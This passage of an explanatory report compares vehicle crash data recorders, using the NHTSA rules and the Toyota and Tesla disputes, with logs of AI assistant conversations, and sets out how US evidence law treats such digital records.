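SAE objected that the study measured how long drivers' actions last, not whether more data would help explain crashes. General Motors said that 8 seconds was more than enough. NHTSA answered that driver error contributes to most crashes, so investigators need to see the driver's actions from the start. The study showed that 5 seconds of data leaves out a lot, but it didn't test how often the missing seconds would change an investigator's conclusion. NHTSA could not quantify the safety benefits.

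### Why makers got more time

NHTSA first gave most manufacturers until September 2027 to comply. SAE and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, petitioned the agency to reconsider the 20-second recording requirement. The carmaker FCA supported the longer recording but petitioned to change the deadline.

Their main practical argument was that recording slightly more data can require a new device. More data take longer to write, so the recorder may need larger capacitors to finish writing after it loses power. Those may not fit on the existing circuit board or in its housing, and a supplier group said a redesigned module might need new crash tests. According to the petitions, developing and installing a recorder can take three to four years, and some makers may already have settled their designs up to model year 2030.

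The alliance estimated the cost at $5.40 per vehicle, plus $8.4 million per manufacturer for development and testing. NHTSA estimated between $0.87 and $2.20 per recorder.

In May 2026 the agency kept the 20-second requirement but gave manufacturers more time to comply. Under NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), 25% of a manufacturer's vehicles with recorders must comply from September 2028, 50% from September 2029, 75% from September 2030 and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032. The agency expects the delay to save the industry between $35.5 million and $89.8 million.

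The safety group Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety opposed the delay. It argued that the changes needed only minor software work and a little memory, and that the last vehicles would comply more than a decade after the deadline Congress had set for the rule.

The alliance had a strong bargaining position because recorders are voluntary. It warned that carmakers might switch off some recorders if they could not redesign them in time. In 2024 NHTSA wrote that it did not share this concern, but by 2026 it gave the risk of losing crash data as a reason for the delay. When record-keeping is voluntary, a regulator has to consider whether a stricter standard will lead some companies to stop keeping records.

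### Protection against tampering

Part 563 does little to stop or reveal tampering. The lock on air bag events prevents the recorder from overwriting data from a serious crash with data from a later one, but no provision addresses people deliberately erasing or changing the data. The rule does not require encryption, hashes, digital signatures, a password or a list of who has read the recorder. Manufacturers may add these protections, but investigators cannot assume that a given recorder has them.

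Thomas Kowalick, a private citizen, told NHTSA in a petition on its 2008 revision of the rule that companies were offering devices to erase recorder data or prevent the recorder from saving any. He wanted the port through which investigators read the data to have a mechanical lock that only the vehicle's owner could open. Part 563 still requires no such lock. The lock would have kept strangers out, but it would not have stopped an owner who caused a crash, who may have the strongest motive to erase the record.

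A vehicle technology group of the IEEE, an engineers' association, raised the issue again in comments on the 2026 rule. It asked NHTSA to adopt an IEEE standard that uses encrypted digital keys to protect recorder data from outsiders while keeping it open to the owner and others with a legal right to it. The agency declined because its proposal had not covered the subject.

Some features can still help to expose tampering or a mix-up. The recorder counts how many times its power has been switched on, and the data include the counts at the crash and at the time someone reads the recorder. Suppose a tow truck took a wrecked car straight to a locked yard, but the second count is 200 higher than the first. Either someone has repeatedly switched the car on since, or the data come from an earlier crash. Reading the recorder also leaves the original data in place, so a second expert can read it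 again and compare. Neither check would catch a forger who could rewrite the memory directly and make the counts match.

### Who owns the data

Under the Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015), data in an event data recorder belong to the vehicle's owner, or to the lessee if the vehicle is leased, whatever the vehicle's age. Congress passed the Act in December 2015 as part of a larger transport law, which settled who owns the data nationwide.

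Other people can get the data only under certain exceptions. EPIC's *Senate Committee Approves Modest Driver Privacy Bill* (2015), from a US privacy group, lists the five in the version that the committee approved:

- a court or administrative order
- the consent of the owner or lessee
- a federal safety investigation, with personal information removed
- emergency medical care after a crash
- traffic safety research, with personal information removed

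Consent must be written, electronic or audio-recorded, according to the law firm Hirst Applegate. The firm also notes that the Act requires the consent of "an owner", who need not have owned the car when it crashed. On that reading, an insurer that takes ownership of a wreck after paying a claim could consent to its own expert reading the recorder.

The Act uses Part 563's definition of a recorder, so it doesn't cover camera footage and probably doesn't cover most of the data that a car sends to its maker's servers. It also gives an injured pedestrian no direct right to the recorder's data. Without the owner's consent, the pedestrian would normally need a court order.

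### The UN rule and the recorder for automated driving

As NHTSA describes it, UN Regulation 160 required recorders in new types of cars and light vans in Europe from July 2022, and in all new ones from July 2024. It lists 23 mandatory items for the period before a crash, while Part 563 requires continuous data on only three. But the UN regulation keeps the older minimum of 5 seconds at two samples a second. A European record may therefore contain more information about the car's systems, while a new American one may contain more about how the crash developed.

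Part 563 does not require any data showing whether a person or the car's software was driving. Its brake item records whether someone pressed the pedal. If the software applied the brakes by itself, a record with only the required items could show the car slowing down with the brake marked "off". Some carmakers voluntarily save the status of cruise control or automatic emergency braking, which would help explain such a record.

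A separate device, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), saves time-stamped markers meant to show whether a person or the machine was driving. An EDR shows how the car moved in the seconds around a crash, so an investigator may need both. The IEEE standard for DSSADs covers only systems that do the driving themselves in at least some conditions. It excludes driver assistance that a person must constantly supervise, although people can disagree about who did what there too.

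NHTSA treats the two recorders as separate subjects and does not require a DSSAD. It is taking part in UN talks on a global regulation for automated driving, which may include a DSSAD. If the US votes for that regulation, the agency will have to begin the process of considering it for American vehicles.

### Choices that a rule for assistants would face

A car can detect a crash as it happens, so its recorder can discard ordinary driving and still save the seconds that matter. An assistant often cannot predict that a conversation will cause harm. The man with bromism had been taking bromide for three months when he went to hospital, and by then a recorder that kept only recent data would have discarded the chat. OpenAI's systems did flag hundreds of Adam Raine's messages, so some dangers could trigger recording, but a log of only the flagged messages would omit much of the context that the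 two sides are arguing about. Continuous recording avoids this problem, and text takes up little space. Its main drawback is the loss of privacy, because the provider would also keep all the conversations that never lead to a dispute.

Fixed fields are easier to define for a car than for an AI assistant. Every carmaker can report speed in kilometres per hour, but no such format exists for advice about diet or grief. A rule could still fix the format of facts recorded alongside the words, such as the time and the model version. Like Part 563, it could require a few items and standardize others only if the provider saves them. The rule would need to define each field carefully, because "answer delivered" could mean that the server sent the text or that it appeared on the user's screen. Similarly, "brake on" in a car's record means only that someone pressed the pedal.

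A reading tool is useful to a car's owner because the recorder is in the car. An assistant's log is usually on the provider's servers, so a rule for assistants would have to give users a right to a copy before a tool could help them. The rule could also require providers to publish the log's format, as NHTSA first proposed for cars, so that an expert could read it without the provider's software.

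Ownership is harder to assign, because a conversation may involve a user, a provider and a deployer, each with some claim to the record. Giving ownership to the user would have helped Jake Moffatt if Air Canada had disputed his screenshot. It would have helped the estate of Suzanne Adams less, because she never used ChatGPT. Under a rule copied from the Driver Privacy Act, her estate would need a court order or the consent of whoever inherited the rights to her son's account to see the record.

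## Two vehicle disputes in which the recorder was tested

Part 563 sets out what a crash recorder must save, but investigators still have to decide how far to trust the recorder when a driver remembers the crash differently. Around 2010, many Toyota drivers said their cars had sped up while they were braking, but the data from most of the recorders didn't match their accounts. In a later dispute over a fatal Tesla crash, Tesla said it didn't have the most detailed record, and experts for the other side found it.

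### Toyota drivers who said they were braking

In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars because a floor mat could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal could stick. Some drivers described sudden acceleration that neither fault explained. They suspected the electronic throttle, in which a computer reads the pedal's position and sets how much air enters the engine. NHTSA inspected 58 Toyotas that had recently crashed and read their recorders. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota data recorders reveal no new causes of sudden acceleration* (2010) reports the results the agency gave Congress in August 2010.

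| What the recorder showed | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| No braking | 35 |
| At least partial braking | 14 |
| Both pedals pressed | 1 |
| A trapped accelerator pedal | 1 |
| Inconclusive data | 1 |
| Data from an earlier incident only | 1 |
| No data | 5 |

The brake stayed off in 60% of the 58 vehicles, or 69% of the 51 whose recorders held usable data from the crash. The 14 cases of partial braking could include anything from a hard stop to a tap just before impact.

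NHTSA (2011) later published the readouts alongside a short account of each incident. The driver of one 2007 RAV4 said the car sped out of control and would not stop because "both the brake and gas pedals were compressed". It crossed an intersection and hit a brick wall. In all 12 of the recorder's readings, the accelerator was fully down and the brake was off.

The driver of a 2010 Camry reported that the car surged after they put a foot on the brake and shifted into Drive. The recorder's readout supports part of this account. The accelerator reading rose first, and the brake came on within about a second. Both pedals then registered as pressed while the car sped up from 2.5 mph to as much as 18.6 mph. One foot pressing both pedals could produce this pattern, as could a driver braking against a false signal from the accelerator.

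The usual explanation for records like the RAV4's is pedal misapplication, which means pressing the accelerator while intending to brake. When the car speeds up, the driver presses harder on what feels like the brake, and can afterwards sincerely remember braking as hard as possible.

Besides the recorder data, according to the National Academies, NHTSA analyzed its whole database of consumer complaints, along with warranty data and crash investigations, and commissioned a study from NASA. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* lists the electronic faults its engineers considered, including poor connections in the pedal sensors, failed transistors in the throttle motor's circuit and electromagnetic interference. NASA found no electronic fault that could open the throttle wide enough to explain the high-speed incidents, but it did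 not claim to have proved that none existed.

After these results, the U.S. Department of Transportation said it was considering rules to require recorders in all passenger vehicles. It was also considering requiring brake override systems, which cut engine power when a driver presses both pedals, and it planned research on whether better pedal design could prevent mistakes.

### Objections to the Toyota readings

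NHTSA chose only cars that had crashed and were from model year 2007 or later. Most of the incidents took place after mid-March 2010, when Toyota supplied the agency with tools to read the recorders. A driver who stopped a runaway car by shifting into neutral would not be in the sample. Toyota was itself under investigation, and had earlier called its recorders experimental and unreliable for reconstructing accidents. Transport Canada, NHTSA's Canadian counterpart, said that its own review of recorder data did not indicate that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

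Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm that investigates product defects and has worked with plaintiffs' lawyers, disputed the recorder data and called NASA's study too narrow. It also argued that Toyota had reproduced sudden acceleration without the car storing a fault code. If so, the absence of fault codes after a crash would not show that the electronics had worked.

A recorder can also accurately save a false signal. If a faulty sensor signals that the pedal is fully pressed, the engine computer may open the throttle, and the recorder will save "full" as if the driver had pressed it. But this would not explain a wrong brake reading, because that signal comes from a different switch. For the RAV4 driver to be right, two separate readings had to be wrong at once, and the brakes had to be unable to stop the car. The critics disputed that brakes always overcome an open throttle.

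Toyota responded to the criticism of its cars by conducting more than 4,000 of its own inspections. It attributed the reports to floor mats, pedal misapplication and normal increases in engine speed, such as when the air conditioning switches on.

The recorders read the pedals only once a second, which limited what they could show in a later case. Robert Ruginis petitioned NHTSA in 2014 after his wife's 2010 Corolla hit a parked vehicle. According to NHTSA's summary, he argued that the recorder data supported her account that the car accelerated after she braked. The agency denied the petition in 2015. A short press on the accelerator could have fallen between two readings, so the pedal data alone could not show whether she had pressed it.

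The drivers' best-known victory came in October 2013, in *Bookout v. Toyota*. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had sped off a highway exit in Oklahoma and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software expert who had examined Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that a memory error could stop part of the program and leave the throttle open without the safety checks catching it. Skid marks supported Bookout's account that she had tried to stop. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages.

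The verdict does not refute the 58 readouts. Bookout's car was too old to be among them, and the jury only had to decide whether a defect had more likely than not caused one crash. Barr explained how the software could fail, but such a failure would leave no trace that could prove it had happened in her car. His evidence does make NASA's study less reassuring, because he reported faults that NASA had not.

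### The data Tesla said it did not have

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed while the driver supervises. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal. It hit a parked SUV and then the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

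Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla and asked for a file the company calls a snapshot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) explains that the Autopilot computer normally packages its data after a crash and sends it to Tesla. The company can turn the data into a video of what the car's systems detected and were about to do. Tesla said it had found camera footage and diagnostic logs but no snapshot. It had searched its index for the identification numbers of the computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded the car had never sent the file.

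The police had tried to get the data much earlier. About two months after the crash, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, according to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. A technician copied some files onto a thumb drive and told Riso that the data was corrupted. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025) reports that Riso never received the Autopilot data. The technician later swore that he had not switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew his statement after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. As in many of the Toyota cases, machine data contradicted a person's account, but here the person worked for the carmaker.

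The plaintiffs obtained the computers from the police in August 2024. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, strongly objected because starting it could destroy the evidence. Experts instead made a bit-for-bit copy of the memory chip, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025). Such a copy includes space the computer has marked as free, where deleted files remain until something overwrites them.

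The hacker opened the copy on a laptop and within minutes found the key data, including confirmation that Tesla's servers had received the snapshot moments after the crash. The car had then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. Electrek adds that the experts recovered the file's name, its location on Tesla's server and its hash, which could be used to check whether a file Tesla produced later was the one the car had sent.

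Tesla admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along and called the failure to find it a reasonable mistake. The plaintiffs alleged years of deliberate concealment, and Electrek took their side. A Tesla Autopilot engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy, Thadani and Siddiqui report. But in April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had meant to withhold or destroy anything. She found the company negligent and ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering and testing the data.

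Greentheonly said that the same recovery would not be possible today because Tesla has tightened access to its crash data. Tighter security can protect a record from tampering, but in this case it would also have left the plaintiffs with only Tesla's word that the file did not exist.

### What the recovered data showed

The video made from the snapshot shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. Meanwhile, the car's software was planning a path through the place where the couple stood. At 62 mph a car covers 91 feet per second, so the detections came about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact.

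Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the data proved McGee had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer stressed that the car had not warned him that the road was ending. A hard stop from 62 mph, at 0.8 g on a dry road, takes about 160 feet, not counting the driver's reaction time. A driver who first reacted at 170 feet would therefore have hit the SUV, and a warning at that point would have come too late. But an attentive driver could have seen the signs and reflectors at the end of the road earlier, and the plaintiffs said that the car's radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact at that speed.

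The parties also described Autopilot's state differently. Electrek reported that the data showed the car was steering itself, that McGee neither braked nor turned the wheel, and that the car's map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering. Tesla (2025) emphasized that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Both descriptions can be correct, because Autopilot handles steering and speed separately. US investigators found that a Tesla driver in a more recent fatal crash in Texas had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

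In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the Key Largo crash and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jury faulted Autopilot's design for letting it work on roads it was not built for and for doing too little to keep drivers attentive.

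Tesla asked for a new trial, partly because the jury had heard so much about the missing data. It argued that its handling of a file after the crash could not show whether the car was defective. Smith had told jurors that the snapshot was "amazingly helpful" to Tesla, in which case the company would have been better off finding it in 2019.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending that summer. In July the Chamber and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also filed briefs supporting Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

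### How to test a machine's record

Investigators should copy the data before they do anything else. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer in the Tesla case, explained that switching on the Autopilot computer starts automatic processes, such as software updates, in the same memory that holds the evidence. The car itself can also be lost, so in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises owners to ask their insurer to hold a wrecked car until they know what happened. For an AI assistant, someone should export the stored conversation and compute its hash before anyone reopens the chat and adds to it.

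It can also be unclear what a reading means. In NHTSA's Toyota readouts, the word "full" appears beside accelerator signals of both 2.70 and 3.71 volts, while a released pedal in one car gave 0.78 volts. If the models used the same scale, "full" could mean a pedal about two-thirds of the way down.

A number can be misread in the same way. The readouts from two Camrys both put the previous event 16,381 milliseconds earlier. The match suggests that this is the highest value the counter can hold, and that the real gap could have been days. In one of these cars, a belted child was in the passenger seat during the earlier event but not the later one. An analyst who took the figure literally would think that the driver had braked from 47 mph about 16 seconds before driving from a parking space into a building. In an assistant's log, a field called "model" might similarly refer to either the model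 the app requested or the one that answered.

The investigator then puts all the records on one timeline. The RAV4's recorder saved two events 9.2 seconds apart. The readings for the first event ended 0.9 seconds before that event, and the readings for the second began 5 seconds before the second event. This leaves a gap of 9.2 + 0.9 − 5 = 5.1 seconds with no pedal data, so the 12 readings with the brake off don't cover the whole episode.

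Time zones can cause larger errors. Electrek reports that Tesla's server stored the snapshot at 6:16 pm Pacific time, which was 9:16 pm in Florida, two minutes after the crash. Someone who overlooked the time zone would place the upload about three hours before the crash. The times on a user's phone, a deployer's server and a provider's server need to be aligned in the same way, ideally using a message that appears in all three.

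Comparing a recorder's data with physical traces can expose errors that the data alone would not. The RAV4 slowed from 53 to 44 mph in four seconds even though its recorder showed the accelerator fully down and the brake off. A steep hill or contact with something could explain this, but so could braking that the recorder missed. Tyre marks, damage and the condition of the brakes might help show which happened. Independent evidence also guards against tampering. *Light-Vehicle Event Data Recorder Technologies* (Gabler, Tsoi and colleagues, 2020) lists commercial services and tools for tampering with the modules that contain recorders. The equivalent for an assistant is a record that its own software did not write, such as a bank's record of a payment or an airline's record of a booking.

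A recorder can be inaccurate even if nobody has tampered with it. In *Evaluation of Event Data Recorders in Full Systems Crash Tests* (2005), Niehoff, Gabler and colleagues compared recorders with laboratory instruments in staged crashes. When a recorder captured an entire frontal crash, its reading of the change in speed was off by just under 6% on average, or about 3 km/h in a change of 50. That result helps little with the Toyota dispute, which depended on the pedal readings. The Toyota readouts are also coarse, with speed in steps of 2 km/h and engine speed in steps of 400 revolutions per minute. A provider could measure the error rate of an assistant's log by running known test conversations and counting how many messages the log missed or mislabelled.

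Finally, the record may have stopped too soon. Niehoff and colleagues found that some recorders stopped before the crash ended and so understated the change in speed. Damage can also make a device harder to read. Gabler and colleagues found water inside one module more than a week after a saltwater test, and a broken connector on another hampered their first attempt to read it. An assistant's log needs a marker at the end of each conversation, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the user stopped typing or the logging failed.

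## What courts require of a digital record

The experts in the Tesla case could test the car's data in any way they thought useful. A court first asks narrower questions to decide whether a jury may see a record. In US federal courts, those questions come from the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states have used as a model for their own rules.

Suppose the man with bromism had sued OpenAI in federal court. He offers a transcript saved on his laptop, in which ChatGPT recommends sodium bromide to replace table salt, and OpenAI says the transcript is wrong. The judge must decide whether there is enough evidence that the transcript is genuine, and whether the rule against hearsay excludes any of the messages. If the transcript passes both tests, the jury decides how far to believe it.

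### Authentication

Under Rule 901(a), a party offering an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims. The judge only has to decide that a reasonable jury could believe the item is genuine, and doesn't have to believe it personally. A user offering a transcript of a conversation with an AI assistant could meet this standard by testifying that he had the conversation and that the transcript matches what he saw.

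The supporting evidence must itself be admissible. *Authenticating Digital Evidence* (2020) cites the prosecution of the baseball player Barry Bonds, in which a federal appeals court held in 2010 that hearsay alone could not authenticate records. Prosecutors wanted to link laboratory records to Bonds through what his trainer had told an employee of the lab, but the trainer refused to testify. The man's sister would face a similar problem if he had died and her only evidence was that he once told her the transcript came from ChatGPT. She could instead point to details in the text that few other people would know.

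Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can also authenticate a record by describing the process or system that made it and showing that the process or system "produces an accurate result". This phrase can be confusing for an assistant's transcript, because the model writes the answer and separate software stores it. To authenticate the transcript, a witness has to show that the software accurately saved what ChatGPT sent, not that the advice was right.

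*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that the rule confuses authenticity with reliability. The law professor Edward Imwinkelried has called for abolishing the rule, but a memo for the committee that proposes changes to the evidence rules warned that this could have unintended effects on simpler machine records.

### Certificates in place of witnesses

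Parties used to pay for witnesses to authenticate electronic records, only to find that the other side had no objection. Since December 2017, a written certificate has been able to replace the witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* gives website contents and app data as examples. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data from a device or file.

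The certificate must contain enough information to authenticate the record if the signer gave the same information as testimony. According to LexBlog, the signer of a certificate for a computer's record of a connected USB device would have to describe how the operating system records connections, why that process is accurate, and how the printout reflects the stored data. An OpenAI engineer certifying a ChatGPT log would need to explain the same kinds of things about the company's servers.

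The signer usually certifies that a copy's hash matches the original's. Above the Law's *Who's Amending the Federal Rules Anyway* (2018) points out the practical difficulty that someone must have computed the first hash, with the right software, when collecting the data. A lawyer who received the man's transcript by email may have no such hash.

A certificate establishes only that a record is authentic. The committee notes in U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* give the example of a certified printout of a defamatory web page, where the defendant can still argue that someone else put the statement there. Similarly, a certified ChatGPT log would not prove who was typing on the man's account.

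The party using a certificate must notify the other side before the trial and give it a chance to inspect the record. According to the notes, a challenger may need technical information about the system, or an expert, and this affects whether the notice was fair. A user challenging a provider's log will often need both the information and an expert.

The man could not certify how OpenAI's servers work, but he may not have to. When a company hands over its own records in a lawsuit, courts generally accept them as authentic if the other side uses them against the company. So if both copies contain the same answer, he would find it easier to authenticate OpenAI's than his own.

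### Hearsay and text written by a model

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 801 defines a statement as an assertion by a person, so a machine's reading is usually not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court applied this to a Google Earth image on which the program had marked a location and labelled it with coordinates. The court said a marker placed and labelled by a person would have been hearsay.

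A chatbot's answer is harder to classify because it reads like a person's assertion and may repeat one. If ChatGPT quotes a chemist's web page, the quoted words are still the chemist's statement. But the model is not a person, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

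In an article summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. He would extend the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, so that courts could use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which statements to admit.

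This change would make little difference to most disputes over advice. The man wants to prove that ChatGPT told him bromide is a good substitute for salt, not that the advice was right, so the words would not be hearsay even if a human adviser had written them. The change would matter more if a party used an assistant's message, "I have cancelled your booking", to prove that the booking was cancelled.

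A user's messages do come from a person, so how a court treats them depends on who offers them as evidence and why. The table shows how a court would probably treat different parts of the log in the man's case.

| Part of the log | What a party wants to prove | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answer | ChatGPT gave this advice | Not hearsay |
| The man's message that he will put bromide on his food | ChatGPT had received this information | Not hearsay |
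| The same message | He planned to eat it | Hearsay, but an exception covers a person's current plans |
| The man's message that he knows the risks, offered by OpenAI | He knew the risks | Admissible as the opposing party's own statement |
| The time saved by the server | When the message arrived | Not hearsay, if the software recorded it automatically |
| An employee's note about the account, offered by OpenAI | What the employee found | Hearsay, but possibly a business record |

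The exception for business records in Rule 803(6) requires that someone with knowledge supplied the information at or near the time of the event, and that the business made and kept such records as a regular practice. The other side can defeat the exception by showing that the source or the method of preparation was untrustworthy.

The exception doesn't normally extend to what a customer tells the business, since the customer has no duty to report accurately. If the man typed that a doctor had approved his diet, OpenAI's log may prove that he typed it, but OpenAI would need another rule, such as the one on an opposing party's statements, to use the message as proof that the doctor approved. A certificate under Rule 902(13) wouldn't help because it doesn't establish any hearsay exception.

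The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) amended Rule 801 so that, from 1 December 2026, a witness's earlier inconsistent statement, such as a message, can count as proof of what it asserts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note*, only statements from a formal proceeding could previously count as proof. Lawyers could use other statements only to make the jury doubt the witness. If Frederick Riehl testified in a federal court today that he had believed ChatGPT's accusation against Mark Walters, the jury could treat his message calling it completely false as evidence that he hadn't believed it.

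The rules also limit selective quotation. If one party introduces part of a statement, Rule 106 lets the other require the introduction of any other part that the jury should, in fairness, consider at the same time. Since December 2023, according to DRI's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence Effective December 1, 2023*, the other party can do so even over a hearsay objection. OpenAI could use the rule to show the jury the messages before and after a cropped screenshot, if someone still has them.

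### Chain of custody

Chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. An examiner who collects a laptop records the time, the place, the serial number and whether the laptop was on, then seals it in a numbered bag. In the laboratory, the examiner connects the storage drive through a write blocker, which lets a computer read the drive without changing it, then copies the whole drive and checks that the hashes of the drive and the copy match.

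The original then goes into storage, and analysts work on further copies. A handling log lists each transfer, with the names of both people, the time and the reason. If an analyst damages a working copy, someone can make another from the stored data and compare the hashes again.

No one can take OpenAI's servers into evidence, so an employee would have to export the conversation. The employee should note which accounts and dates the search covered, the time zone, and any messages omitted, and compute a hash of the export immediately. Even a perfect custody record from that point on wouldn't show that the search had missed a second account.

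Suppose the laptop spent a weekend in an unlocked office before the examiner copied and hashed the drive. Someone might have edited the transcript in that time, and the later hashes couldn't rule it out.

The judge would probably admit the transcript despite the gap in the chain of custody. Someone could have tampered with it during the gap, but a reasonable jury could still find it genuine, which is all Rule 901(a) requires. The Supreme Court noted in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) that such gaps normally affect the weight of evidence rather than its admissibility. OpenAI's lawyers could still ask the examiner in front of the jury who had keys to the office. A judge could exclude an item if the gap left no reasonable basis for finding it genuine.

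### When the log is gone

A company that routinely deletes conversations is not necessarily doing anything wrong. Under the case law, a duty to preserve evidence begins when a party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. A letter from the man's lawyer would put OpenAI on notice, but before that OpenAI would have had little reason to single out his chats. The duty applies to users too, so he could not safely delete messages that hurt his case once he was thinking of suing.

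Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what federal courts can do when a party loses electronic information. It applies only if the party should have preserved the information but didn't take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace it. According to the committee note reproduced by e-Discovery Team, losing one copy may be harmless because electronic information often exists in several places. If OpenAI deleted the chat but the man had a complete export, the court might have nothing to remedy.

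If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". For example, it could let the man tell the jury that the log once existed. The court may impose the most severe measures only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. It may then tell the jury to assume that the log was unfavourable to OpenAI, or decide the case against the company. A court that finds such intent doesn't need separate proof of harm (Skadden, 2018).

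Before this version of the rule took effect in December 2015, several federal appeals courts let juries draw an adverse inference when a party negligently lost evidence. *Rule 37(e)* (2015) explains that the amendment ended this for electronic information but not for physical evidence. A company can therefore face a harsher inference for carelessly losing a crashed car's damaged bumper than for carelessly losing the car's data. Under this rule, the negligence Judge Bloom found in the Tesla case would not have been enough for an adverse inference, even if the snapshot had been permanently lost.

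The rule reduces the pressure on companies to keep everything. According to *Failure to Take Reasonable Steps to Preserve Electronically Stored Information May Cost*, rule-makers worried that parties were spending too much on preservation to avoid severe sanctions. But the rule makes it hard for a user to benefit when a provider carelessly loses the only full copy, since the user has to prove what the provider intended.

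### Proposed rules on AI evidence and deepfakes

Federal rule-makers have spent three years considering whether AI needs new rules of evidence. Their main proposal, Rule 707, would cover AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A party offering such output without an expert would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, as expert testimony must.

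The committee published a draft rule in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no current need for a rule, but others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

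In May 2026 the committee revised the text but did not advance it. The revised version refers to "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as validation tests that show a low error rate. Under the accompanying note, courts would ask what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output.

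The draft rule would not normally apply to the man's transcript, which he offers to prove a conversation took place. It might apply to some of the contents of a provider's log, such as the self-harm flags on Adam Raine's messages. A party could use those flags to show what OpenAI's systems had detected without relying on the flags' accuracy. But if a party used them to prove that he was suicidal, which a psychiatrist would normally assess, the rule would probably require an expert.

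Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June the Standing Committee, which oversees the advisory committee, left Rule 707 for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

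The committee also has a working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), which it hasn't approved. A party alleging that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. A witness's testimony that the item shows what they saw would usually no longer be enough, because even an honest witness can be fooled by a convincing fake.

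In a survey early in 2026, only 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded reported a deepfake challenge, according to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026). The question concerned photographs, video and audio, so the result is weak evidence about disputed chat transcripts. The count also excludes fakes that nobody challenged.

Detecting fakes may not help much as they improve. At the committee's meeting in October 2026, OpenAI's policy counsel Shira Anderson said she did not expect there to be a scientific method for detecting AI-made images in the future. Brinsa describes warning signs, proposed for the draft's official note, that would help a challenger justify an inquiry. They include missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the chain of custody. Such a gap now usually affects only the weight given to an item, but it could then help trigger a stricter test for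 admitting it.

### Timestamps and ledgers in the EU

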